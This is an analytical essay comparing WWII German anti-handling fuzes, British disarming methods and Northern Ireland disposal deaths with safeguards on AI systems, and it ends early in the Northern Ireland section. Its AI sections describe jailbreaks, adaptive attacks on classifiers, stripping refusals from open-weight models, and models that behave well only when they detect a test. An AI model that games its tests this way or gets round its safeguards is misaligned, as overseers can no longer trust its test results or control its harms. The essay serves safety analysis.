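# Anti-handling devices in bomb disposal and what they suggest about AI safeguards that adversaries can probe

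## What anti-handling devices are and what is being compared

Early in the Second World War, British disposal teams made many unexploded German bombs safe by screwing a metal cap onto the electric fuze, which drained the charge that would have set off the bomb. The British publicised these successes to keep up morale. Germany later dropped bombs with a new fuze, the Type 50, which set off the bomb when someone used the standard disarming methods on it.

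In slides for the talk *Cyberwar Before there was Cyber*, University of Auckland researcher Gutmann describes the Type 50 as consisting entirely of traps for people who followed those methods. It is less certain how the Germans learned the methods, and Gutmann reports only a theory that sympathisers in Britain leaked the details.

The Type 50 is an anti-handling device, a mechanism that detonates a munition when someone moves it, opens it or tries to disarm it. The contest between the people who build these devices and the people who disarm them may have a parallel in artificial intelligence. AI developers use safeguards to stop their systems from causing harm, and people who want to get round those safeguards can study them. In some circumstances, the AI systems may also be able to learn how the safeguards work. Whether the parallel is a good one depends on who in AI is compared to the device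 builders and who to the people disarming the devices, and there is more than one way to match them.

### Terms from bomb disposal

A fuze is the part of a munition that sets off the explosive. The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) *Glossary of mine action terms, definitions and abbreviations* (2003) defines it as a device that "initiates an explosive train", the chain of charges that ends in the main filling.

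The UNMAS definition of an anti-handling device comes from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so it covers only devices that protect mines. The term is also used for the wartime fuzes that protected aircraft bombs and for the switches that armed groups have built into improvised explosive devices (IEDs), which are bombs made outside a weapons factory. A booby trap is similar, but its victim disturbs something that looks harmless, whereas the victim of an anti-handling device knows the object is a bomb and has a plan for dealing with it.

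That plan is the render-safe procedure, the ordered steps a disposal team follows to stop a particular device from exploding. In a 2019 entry, UNMAS describes it as using tools and methods to interrupt the device's functions or separate its components. The disposal officer is the person who disarms the device. In the British Army in Northern Ireland, this was an ammunition technical officer (ATO).

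Bomb disposal was nearly new in Britain when the war began. According to HistoryNet, the British Army had no bomb disposal experts in the summer of 1939. RAF Museum curator Burnet (2020) writes that a civilian specialist, Arthur Merriman, and an air force officer, Eric Moxey, dealt with the country's first unexploded bombs of the war in Shetland late that year.

On a wartime job in London, a warden would have the buildings evacuated and close the roads within 600 yards, according to Spartacus Educational's *Bomb Disposal Unit*. The team then dug down to the bomb and read the number on the head of the fuze. HistoryNet explains that this number indicated whether the fuze worked on impact, after a delay, or when someone disturbed the bomb, and that the officer usually could not find out until he was next to it. The next step depended on the type of fuze. The RAF BD Association's *RAF Bomb disposal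 equipment from ww2 until modern times* describes two of the tools. The cap discharged electric fuzes, and the team then jerked the fuze as a check. A large electromagnet stopped the clockwork in delay fuzes, while someone listened through a stethoscope to make sure the ticking had stopped. The team could then move the bomb somewhere safer. A 2,200-pound bomb that fell beside St Paul's Cathedral in September 1940 took several days to remove, and a lorry carried it through cleared streets to Hackney Marshes.

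Each step in that sequence is something a bomb designer can attach a trap to, provided he knows about the step or can guess it. The US Army's field manual FM 20-32, which deals with mines, sorts anti-handling devices by the act that sets them off:

- An anti-lifting device fires when someone lifts the mine or pulls it out of its hole.
- An anti-disturbance device fires when someone lifts, tilts or otherwise disturbs the mine.
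- An anti-defuzing device fires when someone tries to remove the fuze.
- An anti-disarming device fires when someone tries to set the arming mechanism to safe.

These classes differ in how much the designer has to know about disposal work. The designer of an anti-disturbance device needs to know almost nothing about it, since anyone who deals with a bomb will sooner or later move it. Designing an anti-defuzing device, such as the German ZUS 40, requires at least a guess that the officer will pull the fuze out. The ZUS 40 sat hidden beneath another fuze and fired when someone withdrew that fuze.

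Finding an anti-handling device in a bomb does not show that the other side had learned anything. The Type 50 is somewhat better evidence of learning, because it fired in response to a particular British tool, but an engineer who understood his own fuzes might have foreseen that tool without a spy's help.

Armies fit anti-handling devices to only some of their mines, but a clearance team cannot tell which, so it has to work as though every mine had one.

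### Safeguards on AI systems

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text, then train them further to answer requests and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop the system from causing harm, and developers generally use several at once.

Refusal training happens before anyone outside the company uses the model. The developer gives the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it refuses similar requests that were not in its training. This training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. The tendency to refuse is mixed in with everything else the model can do, rather than being a separate component. The parameters usually still contain the knowledge needed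 to answer the refused requests.

A classifier, by contrast, is a separate model that screens the user's input, the main model's output, or both, and blocks whatever it flags as harmful. The developer can retrain or replace it without changing the main model.

Monitoring covers a longer period. People or programs search records of conversations and the system's actions, much of the time after the fact, for patterns that a single message would not reveal, such as one user splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking pieces. Account checks deal with who is asking. A developer may verify a customer's identity, ban an account, or reserve the riskiest functions for organisations it has vetted.

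In pre-release tests, the developer or an outside group measures what dangerous things a model can do and tries to provoke it into doing them. The results help the developer decide which other safeguards the model needs and whether to release it, though the tests themselves don't block anything.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many people who use jailbreaks copy an existing one and hope it works, while an adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack against it. A filter that stops every jailbreak now in circulation has so far faced only attacks written without knowledge of it, so that result doesn't show how well it would stop an adaptive attacker.

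Most of these safeguards also depend on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (also called weights) and run or alter the model on their own machines. The developer's classifiers, monitoring and account checks are not part of the download. The model keeps its refusal training, but whoever downloads it can train it further and may be able to remove the refusals. A model has tamper resistance if its refusals are hard to remove this way.

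### Three ways to line up the two fields

There are at least three sensible ways to match the people and objects in bomb disposal with those in AI safety.

| Mapping | Bomb-maker or fuze designer | Device | Disposal officer | Render-safe procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuser as bomb-maker | A person seeking harmful help | The attack, such as a jailbreak | The developer | The safeguard |
| Model as device | Nobody in particular | The model | The developer or an outside tester | Tests and corrective training |
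| Developer as fuze designer | The developer | The released model with its safeguards | A person trying to strip the safeguards out | Further training |

Most people would probably first think of the misuser as the bomb-maker. The safeguard is then a routine that the developer applies to every request, and misusers who learn the routine might build requests to defeat it. On this reading, the wartime case suggests that developers should be careful about what they publish.

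People attacking AI safeguards can probably learn much faster, though. A German designer could not watch what happened to a bomb after it landed in London, so he depended on published stories and perhaps on informants. Gutmann notes that once the British began keeping their methods secret, the Germans no longer knew which designs were working. Someone trying jailbreaks gets a reply in seconds and can try again immediately.

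If the model is compared to the device, the procedure is a test or a round of training meant to remove some bad behaviour. The concern is that the model itself responds to the procedure. Some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass its tests and still be dangerous. Unlike an anti-handling device, which someone designs, this behaviour could emerge from training without anyone intending it.

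It would also be harder to notice than a bomb. When an anti-handling device worked, the explosion at least gave other disposal officers reason to suspect something new, whereas a model that passes a test only because it recognised the test produces a good test report, which gives no reason for suspicion.

Comparing the developer to the fuze designer swaps the sides. The developer wants to make a mechanism hard to remove, and the disposal officer corresponds to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and wants to remove its refusals. This makes the history easy to misread, because every British success against a German fuze corresponds to an adversary defeating a safeguard.

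Some of that history is discouraging for AI safeguards. Gutmann describes how the British recovered an intact Y fuze, a later German anti-handling type, in 1943, and how disposal teams found a way to disable such fuzes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has an intact specimen from the start and can copy it freely. A mistake could also kill a disposal officer, while someone who botches the retraining of a model loses some computing time and starts again from a fresh copy.

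These mappings lead to different conclusions about, for example, whether a developer should publish the details of how a safeguard works. If the misuser is the bomb-maker, there is a fair case for withholding at least some of the details. If the model is the device, the concern is that the model itself could learn them, for instance from published descriptions of a test that end up in the next model's training data. If the developer is the fuze designer, little is left to hide once the parameters are public, so a safeguard that relied on secrecy would be a poor choice.

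Someone who switches between the mappings without noticing can use the bomb disposal record to support almost any policy, so the later sections name the mapping in use.

### What the evidence has to answer

Whichever mapping applies, the questions are whether protective measures weaken once the other side knows about them, how fast they weaken, and which kinds last.

It is hard to show that a measure stopped working because attackers learned how it works, since bombs also change, models become more capable, and more people join in the attack. In the opening case, a method was publicised and then a fuze appeared that defeated it. That sequence is suggestive, but the link between the publicity and the fuze rests on a theory about sympathisers. Records showing what the fuze designers knew would be stronger evidence, as would an experiment that tests the same safeguard against some attackers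 who know how it works and others who do not.

Speed matters because defenders can respond too. A safeguard that holds for a year is good enough if its replacement takes a month to build, but one that holds for a week is good enough only if the defender can replace it within days.

A plausible guess is that a measure lasts longer when it does not depend on the opponent's ignorance. Moxey, the officer from Shetland, later developed a fuze extractor that let the team take cover while it pulled the fuze. A German designer who knew all about the extractor could still have made the bomb explode, but with luck nobody would have been next to it. Burnet notes that someone still had to fit the extractor to the bomb and walk back afterwards to confirm that the fuze was out, and that the machine did not always work.

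UNMAS now distinguishes remote from semi-remote actions. In a remote action the operator never has to leave the control point, while in a semi-remote action the operator places a tool beside the device by hand and withdraws before using it. Moxey's extractor was semi-remote, and the remaining danger came during the time spent beside the bomb. A comparable AI safeguard would limit the harm even when an attacker fully understood it and got past it. It is not obvious which of the safeguards described above would do this.

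The following sections group the evidence by kind because each kind has different weaknesses. War records describe determined opponents with lives at stake, but they have no control groups, and secrecy and the deaths of witnesses leave gaps. Studies across several conflicts have larger numbers but combine very different bombs and armies. Theory gives exact answers about simplified situations. In an experiment on an AI safeguard, researchers can change one thing at a time, though the attackers are often researchers too, with a budget and a deadline. Accounts of safeguards in everyday use involve real attackers, but much of the information comes from companies that choose what to release. A war record and a controlled experiment that agree are much less likely to share a flaw than ten war stories that agree.

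## The wartime record: German fuzes and British disposal methods, 1939 to 1945

In May 1939, four months before the war, the War Office circulated what it knew about German bombs to the officers who would have to deal with unexploded ones. The notes, in the RAF BD Association's *Ammunition Bulletin Number one*, describe a Rheinmetall electric fuze that could set off a bomb on impact or after a delay of days, and could also include a booby trap "to prevent withdrawal or burst when the bomb is moved". The British therefore expected anti-handling devices before Germany had bombed them, and before they had any disposal methods for a German designer to learn about.

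Gutmann treats what followed as a security arms race. He calls each British method a "hack" and each German change a "counterhack", as if the disposal teams were breaking into a computer system. This is a useful way to arrange the events, but "counterhack" implies that the Germans were responding to a British method, and the dates rule that out in at least one case. The list below roughly follows his order. Most of its dates show when the British encountered a device and someone survived to report it, so Germany may already have had the device for some time.

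### Seven moves

1. The electric fuze and the discharge tool, up to June 1940. Rheinmetall began work on the fuze in 1926 and secretly compared 250 electric fuzes with 250 mechanical ones in Russia in 1931 and 1932, according to Gutmann. The aircraft charged the fuze through contacts in its head as the bomb fell away. The British cap, known as the Crabtree discharger, drained the charge through the same contacts. It worked on the Type 15, an impact fuze that many bombs carried when raids on Britain began in June 1940.

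2. The redesigned fuze and the liquid discharger, summer and autumn 1940. HistoryNet reports that a Type 25 fuze killed the first man who used the Crabtree discharger on one. For a while teams pulled fuzes out with a long string from behind a wall. One fuze they recovered this way was a dud, and examiners found that the tool would work if the officer first changed a setting on the fuze. A later tool pumped a conductive liquid into the fuze, which drained the charge in about half an hour.

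3. The Type 17 and the magnetic clock-stopper, summer and autumn 1940. The Type 17 used clockwork to delay the explosion for up to about 80 hours, and the dischargers had no effect on the clock. Officers could not tell how much time was left. Once the British had an intact clock to study, they built an electromagnet weighing 90 kilograms to jam its steel parts. Gutmann writes that the Germans later made the clock much quieter, which would have made it harder for a team to hear whether it had stopped.

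4. The ZUS 40 and steam, from about August 1940. With a ZUS 40 underneath, a team could stop a Type 17 but could not safely take it out. The British found this out from a specimen that failed to work. Their answer was to leave the fuze where it was, cut into the bomb and melt out the explosive with steam, so that the fuze had little left to set off.

5. The Type 50, August 1940. This fuze armed itself only after the bomb had come to rest, and then fired at the slightest movement. HistoryNet mentions the vibration from a bus 100 yards away. The Crabtree discharger set it off, and so did the heavy magnet if the bomb carried a Type 50 beside its Type 17. The British had a specimen by the middle of August, thanks to Stuart Archer, an officer in Wales. Teams later made the Type 50 safe with the liquid discharger and only then attached the magnet.

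6. The Y fuze and liquid oxygen, January 1943. A battery powered this fuze, and its switches detected tilting in any direction. From the outside it looked much like an ordinary Type 25. An early specimen had a fault, which gave the British a chance to study it. They chilled the battery with liquid oxygen until it stopped supplying current, then pulled the fuze out.

7. Cold-resistant batteries, October 1944. By then, Gutmann writes, teams preferred dry ice because it was easier to carry. New batteries kept working at that temperature. The teams went back to liquid oxygen, but the time they had to remove a chilled fuze fell from 20 minutes to 10.

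The British usually learned about German designs from a captured fuze. It is much less clear how the Germans learned about British disposal methods, because these accounts include no German document showing what the designers knew. Their knowledge of those methods is inferred from the fuzes they built.

### Dates that do not fit the chain

The Type 50 fuze cannot have been designed in response to the British magnetic clock-stopper, though HistoryNet makes it look that way by having the fuze arrive just as the clock-stopper came into service. Archer's George Cross citation, in Lord Ashcroft Medals' *Bertram Stuart Trevelyan Archer GC*, dates his Type 50 specimen to 17 August 1940. The clock-stopper came some weeks after 2 September, when he made another recovery. Burnet (2020), in *A short history of RAF bomb disposal*, dates the first British identification of the fuze to September 1940,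 which would still have left the Germans no time to respond to the clock-stopper.

The Germans may have decided to pair the two fuzes after hearing about the magnet. An award record in Royal Engineers Bomb Disposal's *George Medal* describes a bomb at Godalming on 28 October 1940 with both a Type 17 and a Type 50. But the pairing required no inside knowledge either, because anything the British did about a clockwork fuze would probably involve touching the bomb.

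Gutmann also says the Type 50 defeated the liquid discharger, because shorting out the fuze's circuit would fire it. HistoryNet and Spartacus Educational describe the liquid discharger as the British answer to the Type 50, and the award records fit their version better. Lewis Gerhold's team made a Type 50 safe at a Lanarkshire colliery in May 1941, and John Gray did the same in Plymouth in August 1943, each on a bomb that also had a Type 17.

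The Crabtree discharger remained in use after its supposed defeat. In May 1941 Charles Davies used a two-pin discharger, apparently the same tool, on the fuzes of twelve bombs at an aircraft factory in Christchurch. When he tested the fuzes afterwards, two were still live.

Steaming out the explosive was the method that stayed in use longest. Teams used it against bombs with the ZUS 40, the Type 50 and the Y fuze, and award records describe army officers steaming out a German bomb beside a sewer in Putney in 1959. The method did not depend on how the fuze's circuit worked, so a German designer who knew all about it would still have had trouble stopping it. He could make the work more dangerous with a more sensitive fuze, and the slowness of the job already suited him. Still, the method's long use is what one would expect if methods last longer when they don't rely on the opponent's ignorance.

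### Archer at Llandarcy

On 2 September 1940, six tanks were burning at the National Oil Refineries at Llandarcy, near Swansea, after a heavy raid. Unexploded bombs lay in and around the tank farm, and the fire services could not go in until someone had dealt with them, according to The Independent's *Stuart Archer*. Archer, a 25-year-old architect with four days' training in bomb disposal, chose the bomb he thought most urgent, which had gone into the ground beside or beneath a tank that was not yet alight.

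His sappers dug down to it in 15-minute relays. Three other bombs exploded around them while they worked. They found a 250-kilogram bomb with the clock of its Type 17 fuze ticking.

Archer opened the case, scraped out the powdered explosive with a trowel and reached inside. The impact had damaged the fuze pocket, the tube that holds the fuze, and he worked the pocket loose with the fuze still in it. He came up after two hours in the shaft, went to a safer spot and pulled the fuze out with pliers. There was a flash and a crack, but no explosion. Underneath the clock he found a ZUS 40 that had failed to work properly, probably because water had got in. According to his citation, it was apparently the first anyone had successfully removed.

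HistoryNet and Gutmann both date Archer's find to August, but the citation, The Independent and Victoria Cross Online's *Bertram Stuart Trevelyan Archer GC (Direct Recipient)* all give 2 September. HistoryNet says the find gave scientists the clock they needed to design the magnet, while Gutmann describes it as the discovery of the ZUS 40. Both are probably right, because the clock and the ZUS 40 came out of the same fuze pocket.

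Six days earlier, Eric Moxey, the inventor of the fuze extractor, had gone to RAF Biggin Hill to deal with two bombs that seemed to have new features, possibly including the ZUS 40. He knew as much about the job as almost anyone, but the second bomb killed him, according to the RAF Museum's *Fuze Extractor Freddy Mark 1*. The day before that, near Croydon, Wallace Andrews had to extract a fuze if he could, according to Royal Engineers Bomb Disposal. Archer thought plenty of others had pulled out a Type 17 before him, "but they had been blown up, whereas I hadn't".

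The British could learn much more from German devices that failed than from ones that worked. A working ZUS 40 destroyed itself and usually killed anyone who saw it operate. The Type 25 they learned from was a dud, and so was the first Y fuze. Gutmann also describes a naval mine that overshot the Clyde and landed near Dumbarton. The team drilled holes in it and shone a light inside, not knowing that it contained a light-sensitive trap. They survived because the impact had shaken some of the wiring loose.

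People also died obtaining specimens, because a team that wanted one had to do more than make the area safe. The 1939 notes advised officers to leave a bomb in open ground alone for ten days and then blow it up where it lay. But the War Office wanted the Type 50 for experiments, so when a cord failed to pull one out at Moulton on 17 August, Archer removed it by hand with a pick head, well aware that it might be a trap.

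### Gough's committee

The fuzes that officers recovered went to scientists working under Herbert Gough, the Director-General of Scientific Research at the Ministry of Supply. Gough, an engineer who had spent much of his career studying metal fatigue, became chairman of the government's new Unexploded Bomb Committee in 1940. According to Spartacus Educational's *Herbert Gough*, he set up a research sub-committee that brought together scientists from the main ministries and laboratories every week and coordinated experiments on fuzes. One of its first decisions was to commission a company to make a fuze discharger.

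This let the British turn one officer's luck into instructions for everyone else. Officers sent in fuzes, scientists took them apart, and new tools went back to the teams. HistoryNet credits the liquid discharger to an army officer, Cyril Martin, and an air force officer, John Rowlands. John Hudson, a horticultural adviser who had joined the research team, made it a rule to try each new method twice himself before he let the teams use it, according to HistoryNet's profile of him.

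Gough also formed an experimental field unit under the Earl of Suffolk, a civilian whose health had kept him out of the army. Suffolk worked with his secretary, Beryl Morden, and his driver, Fred Hards, and dealt with 34 bombs. His work included developing a way to burn out the explosive when steam did not work. In May 1941 an old, rusty bomb exploded while he was working on it on marshes outside London, killing him, Morden, Hards and several soldiers. Fourteen people had been near the bomb, which Hudson and others thought inexcusable because the rules allowed only those who had to be there.

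Gutmann compares several of the British methods to side-channel attacks, which bypass a computer's security by exploiting its physical behaviour, such as its power use, rather than its logic. A designer could arrange a fuze's circuit so that every obvious attempt to disarm it fired the bomb. But the fuze still relied on a battery, which cold could disable, or a clock with steel parts, which a magnet could stop. The scientists looked for conditions that the designer had not allowed for.

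New methods took time to reach the people who needed them. Charles Davies dealt with 36 bombs in the top priority category, nearly all before the right instruments came into use. In December 1940, some months after the clock-stopper was invented, Clifford Green removed a Type 17 fuze in Gravesend with a hammer, a cold chisel and a screwdriver, and it fired ten minutes after he had finished.

### The first Y fuze

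The British responded faster in 1943, but their response is hard to reconstruct because accounts disagree about where the first specimen came from. Gutmann places it under the Bakerloo line of the London Underground. A contributor to British Ordnance Collectors Network's *The German Y fuze sectioned* places it at Lord's cricket ground. HistoryNet's profile of Hudson names no place, but describes a bomb whose case had split open. Victoria Cross Online's *Cyril Arthur Joseph Martin GC MC (Direct Recipient)* describes Martin working in a Battersea warehouse on a bomb with a new type of fuze.

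The first two places may well be the same. In 1943 a branch of the Bakerloo line ran through St John's Wood, close to Lord's, so a bomb there could have ended up near the tunnel. Gutmann and the collector also agree on the main point, that part of the fuze was not working. The collector blames a broken solder joint, while Gutmann suggests possible sabotage but gives no evidence. According to Gutmann, the officer mistook the fuze for a Type 25 and used the liquid discharger on it, which would have killed him if the fuze had been working properly.

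A different bomb, in Battersea, was one of several that fell on the night of 17 January and did not explode. It landed on a lathe in a warehouse full of machine tools from America. Martin decided to take the explosive out and leave the fuze alone. The usual steaming equipment was too risky, so he and a Lieutenant Deans softened the TNT with short bursts from a hand-held nozzle and scraped it away a little at a time. They started on the afternoon of 20 January and finished at half past eight the next morning.

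On 24 January, Hudson tried liquid oxygen on a third bomb, near the Albert Bridge. The cord for pulling out the fuze broke, so he went back into the crater and twisted the fuze out by hand. According to Royal Engineers Bomb Disposal, this took 23 minutes, three more than the safe time, which Gutmann also puts at 20 minutes. Royal Engineers Bomb Disposal dates the job to June 1943, but this must be an error, because the official notice of Hudson's medal had already appeared in April.

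If the faulty specimen came from the same raid, the British were using a new method on the new fuze about a week after first encountering it. They were this fast partly because they were lucky and partly because they already had a research team. The method was still dangerous. On 4 February the oxygen set an officer's clothes on fire, and Martin, after helping him, went back down the shaft alone to finish the job.

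It is uncertain whether Germany ever responded to this method. Gutmann writes that the cold-resistant batteries came into service in October 1944, but Hudson later reported that the Germans never used the Y fuze again. Both could be true if the new version reached German stores but Hudson's teams never encountered it. Even if the batteries existed, they may not have been a response, since a battery that works in the cold is also useful in a bomb carried at high altitude.

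### Markings and X-ray images

The numbers on German fuzes followed a strict pattern. According to Gutmann, a number ending in 5 meant an impact fuze, one ending in 7 a delay fuze, and one ending in 0 a fuze that reacted to disturbance. He considers this pattern the biggest flaw in the German system.

He suggests that the practice dated from the Spanish Civil War, when German aircraft bombed ground that their own side was about to capture. German armourers would then have to make the unexploded bombs safe, and clear numbers would help them. This is only a hypothesis, but if German armourers made these fuzes safe, German engineers did not need newspaper reports to learn how someone might do it.

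The fuze numbers were not always enough to identify the danger. A ZUS 40 was invisible from outside, so any Type 17 might have one. The first Y fuze was marked as a Type 25 with an extra letter, and its finder had no reason to worry about the letter. Impact could also make a number unreadable. At Gravesend, Green did not know he was dealing with a Type 17 until he had broken the top off it.

X-ray images avoided this problem because a team could see the mechanism itself. Gutmann writes that they became standard for Y fuzes and other suspected traps, with radon as the radiation source. In June 1944 a flying bomb came down intact in Sussex with an unmarked fuze in a side pocket. Hudson's team X-rayed it and saw a Type 17 clock. The job took them nine days, and they found that the clock had stopped with 32 minutes left to run.

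The British also overlooked their own patent office as a source, according to the association that published the 1939 notes. German firms had patented most of their bomb equipment and fuzes in Britain to protect their manufacturing rights.

### Did publicity teach the Germans?

Gutmann gives no example of sympathisers leaking disposal methods, and no date for the press stories that might have prompted a leak. The evidence for the leak theory is weak, and the dates count against it in the case of the first traps.

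The War Office notes of May 1939 already mention devices against withdrawal and movement. Regular raids on Britain began in June 1940, when only 20 unexploded bombs were awaiting disposal. Archer had a Type 50 fuze by 17 August. If publicity had prompted that fuze, German engineers would have had to hear of a British method, then design, test, manufacture and deliver a new electric fuze within about eleven weeks. It is much more likely that they already had it.

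Some of the best-known publicity also came too late to help design the Type 50 or the ZUS 40. Papers Past's *GEORGE CROSS*, a New Zealand newspaper report datelined London, 1 October, covers the awards for removing the bomb at St Paul's. By then the British had held a Type 50 for six weeks and a ZUS 40 for four. There may have been earlier stories, but even a detailed one would not have been much use to a designer unless it explained how a team disarmed a bomb.

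The theory is more plausible for later changes. By January 1943 the Germans had had more than two years to find out about the liquid discharger, and the Y fuze was apparently meant to resist every known method. But if Gutmann is right that British secrecy began once the ZUS 40 and Type 50 had appeared, the British had been keeping their methods secret for a long time before the Y fuze appeared. Either the Germans learned the methods anyway, perhaps from prisoners or captured equipment, or they designed a very good trap without knowing them. Secrecy may still have delayed the Y fuze, but there is no way to tell by how much.

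It is also hard to say how complete the secrecy was. The account of Archer's work lists the fuzes he recovered and mentions the ZUS 40, and Lord Ashcroft Medals presents it as the citation from the *London Gazette* of September 1941. If the *Gazette* printed it, the government told Germany that it had an intact specimen. But the text may come from a confidential recommendation, as the similar accounts on the Royal Engineers Bomb Disposal site do.

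In 1943 the British government also suppressed news of the disruption that small anti-personnel bombs had caused in Grimsby and Cleethorpes, to avoid encouraging Germany to drop more. This secrecy hid whether the weapon was working rather than how the British were dealing with it.

Secrecy also made bomb disposal harder for the British. In October 1943 James Allen had to remove seven unexploded British bombs near Salerno, Italy, all with long-delay fuzes and anti-handling devices. Disposal teams had not yet received the design of these bombs or instructions for disarming them. A later section discusses when it helps to keep a method secret.

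### Traps and ordinary dangers

Many of the dangers disposal officers faced were not designed to target them. The Type 15 and Type 25 were ordinary impact fuzes, with switches that closed when the bomb hit the ground. If a bomb failed to explode, hammering at a jammed fuze could close the same switches.

The Type 17 is harder to classify. After the war, the Luftwaffe's chief of bomb equipment said it was meant to disrupt industry, transport and the public, and also to tie up disposal teams. But its clock ran down whether or not anyone was there. Some clocks stopped on impact and started again when someone disturbed the bomb, occasionally more than a year later. These restarts were malfunctions, but they killed people in the same way as a trap would.

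The ZUS 40 was a true anti-handling device, but besides killing people, it had the obvious purpose of keeping a delay fuze in the bomb until the delay ran out.

The case for calling the Type 50 and the Y fuze weapons against disposal officers is stronger, and it doesn't depend on knowing what the designers intended. Neither fuze could set off a bomb on impact. The Type 50 armed only after the bomb had come to rest, and then fired only if the bomb was disturbed. A passer-by or a heavy vehicle might have disturbed a buried bomb, but the person digging it out was the most likely to do so.

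These distinctions matter for counting deaths. A report that a Type 17 killed an officer could mean that the clock ran out, that a stopped clock restarted, or that a ZUS 40 worked as designed, and afterwards there was often no way to tell which.

### Bombs and casualties

HistoryNet and Spartacus Educational both put the number of unexploded bombs at about 50,000 for the whole war. HistoryNet reports that, of roughly 10,000 disposal workers, nearly 400 died and another 200 were seriously injured. That is about one death for every 125 bombs. Spartacus Educational's figure of 490 deaths is higher because it runs to 1947.

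Spartacus Educational counts 123 killed and 67 wounded by the end of 1940, so roughly a third of the wartime deaths came in the first few months of heavy bombing. The dead don't usually outnumber the wounded by almost two to one, but these people were often right next to the bomb.

Gutmann gives a figure of 10,000 unexploded bombs for 1940, of which 8,000 were defused and 1,000 detonated. He names no source and doesn't account for the other 1,000. A government report quoted by HistoryNet gives 2,608 reported bombs for the week ending 21 September and 1,273 for the week ending 12 October. If the number fell steadily, those four weeks produced about 7,800 reports, which makes 10,000 for the whole year look low, although the government report also says that some reports were false alarms. Gutmann's figures are probably of the right order of magnitude, but they aren't reliable enough to calculate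 a precise success rate.

The same report shows deaths rising from nine to 21 a week over this period while the number of reported bombs halved. It attributes the rise to men being rushed through training. New fuzes were also coming into use, and the number of disposal sections in London had grown from 12 at the start of the raids to 55, which put many more people at risk. It is impossible to say how many of the extra deaths German traps caused.

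Gutmann also states that a bomb disposer could expect to live for ten weeks. This is wrong for the war as a whole, since about 96 per cent of them survived it. HistoryNet limits the claim to officers in the first months of the Blitz, which is more believable. A life expectancy of ten weeks means roughly one officer in ten dies each week. With one officer in each of London's 55 sections, five or six would die each week, out of 21 deaths in all ranks.

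The death rate among officers cannot have stayed that high for long. The army planned to have 88 sections in London by late October. At the same rate, nearly 100 of their officers would have died before the end of the year. That would leave very few of the 123 deaths to account for the sergeants, the sappers and everyone who had died earlier. The ten-week figure may apply only to a few terrible weeks in the autumn of 1940.

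### Allied traps and the survivors' record

Britain and the United States built anti-handling fuzes too. According to Burnet, the No 37 pistol, a British fuze designed to fire if a German tried to dismantle it, also killed several British disposal specialists. From late 1942, American bombs could carry chemical fuzes with delays of up to six days that also fired if someone tried to unscrew them.

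Some wartime bombs are still in the ground. In June 2010, a 500-kilogram Allied bomb with a chemical long-delay fuze exploded in Göttingen while a German team was preparing to make it safe, killing three of them and wounding six. Corrosion makes these old fuzes more sensitive, so both age and design may have contributed to the explosion.

The Allied fuzes weaken the case that German designers must have been tracking British disposal methods. A bomb set to explode in three days is of little use if the enemy can take the fuze out on the first day, so anyone who builds a delay fuze has a good reason to protect it against withdrawal, even without intelligence on the enemy's methods.

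Most of the surviving evidence about the contest comes from the British, who won and could talk about it afterwards. Gough's biography in IMechE's *1949* records that he gave a public lecture on bomb disposal in 1946. Much of the detail about individual bombs comes from medal recommendations, whose writers had good reason to stress the danger and the officer's courage. These sources are fairly good evidence of what the British did and when, particularly where an award is dated and two accounts agree.

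They are much worse evidence for how common the traps were. Officers who pulled out a fuze with a working ZUS 40 beneath it were killed before they could report it, and those who blew up a bomb from a distance might never know whether it had one. The date when someone first survived a device can also be mistaken for the date when the enemy invented it.

One contributor to the British Ordnance Collectors Network discussion cites a Luftwaffe manual that gives the Y fuze's name as "(50) B", making it a version of the Type 50. The contributor says the "y" is just part of the factory's code.

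## The Northern Ireland record: disposal deaths and what reduced them

When British troops went onto the streets of Northern Ireland in August 1969, the Army dealt with homemade bombs much as it had in the nineteenth century. One or two men walked up to the bomb and took it apart by hand. Over the next three decades, the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and join the Republic of Ireland, planted thousands of bombs in the region. Loyalist groups, which opposed the IRA, also planted bombs.

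The Troubles in Northern Ireland left much better records than the Blitz for measuring how dangerous disposal work was. Officials counted the bombs each year, and there is a name and a date for each disposal death. So it is possible to check whether deaths fell because the work became safer or because there was less of it.

### A study of every fatal incident

The most direct analysis is *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis. Its core is a case study of each incident in which a member of a disposal team died, and it also covers incidents that killed nobody but influenced how teams worked. The author then looks for patterns in the successful attacks on teams and follows the Army's response through its regulations and training publications. The thesis discusses equipment and the selection of operators separately.

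According to the thesis, 17 ATOs and three other team members died. By 2007 the teams had dealt with over 56,000 incidents and made over 6,300 IEDs safe, which works out at one death for every 2,800 incidents or every 315 bombs made safe. Only about one call in nine ended with a team making a bomb safe. Many of the others must have been false alarms, hoaxes or bombs that had already exploded.

Most of the deaths came in the early 1970s, when the bombers had the least experience, and disposal apparently became safer even as the bombers became more skilled. The thesis attributes this to the Army learning from its casualties, and argues that the most important changes were conceptual. Safety came "not from out-braving the bombs, but from outthinking the bombers". The Army turned what it had learned into principles and rules for its teams.

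The *Memorial Wall* of Felix Fund, a charity for the bomb disposal community, lists 28 names for Northern Ireland between 1971 and 2000, eight more than the thesis. The memorial also includes deaths in training and members of search teams, who look for hidden bombs and weapons. These additions probably account for most or all of the difference.

One explosion shows how much the count depends on the definition. Hansard's *army and police casualties* names four soldiers who died in South Armagh on 17 July 1975: an infantry major, two men from the Royal Army Ordnance Corps (the corps that supplied the ATOs) and a Royal Engineers sergeant. Felix Fund lists all of them except the major. A count of disposal teams would probably include only the two Ordnance Corps men, and a count of ATOs might include only one of them, Warrant Officer Edward Garside.

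The Northern Ireland totals exclude men who died in Great Britain in the same years, such as Roger Goad in August 1975. The totals for bombs also vary. According to a description of the book *A Special Kind of Courage* on the literary agency David Higham's site, 321 EOD, the Army's disposal unit in Northern Ireland, answered over 50,000 calls and dealt with over 5,500 real devices. The description dates from when peace was still emerging, so its figures should be lower than the ones for 2007.

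### Castlerobin and the Europa Hotel

On 9 September 1971 Captain David Stewardson went to deal with a bomb outside Castlerobin Orange Hall, north of Lisburn. It exploded and killed him. He was the first ammunition technical officer (ATO) to die in the campaign, according to the Northern Ireland Veterans' Association's *Captain David Anthony Stewardson (RAOC)*.

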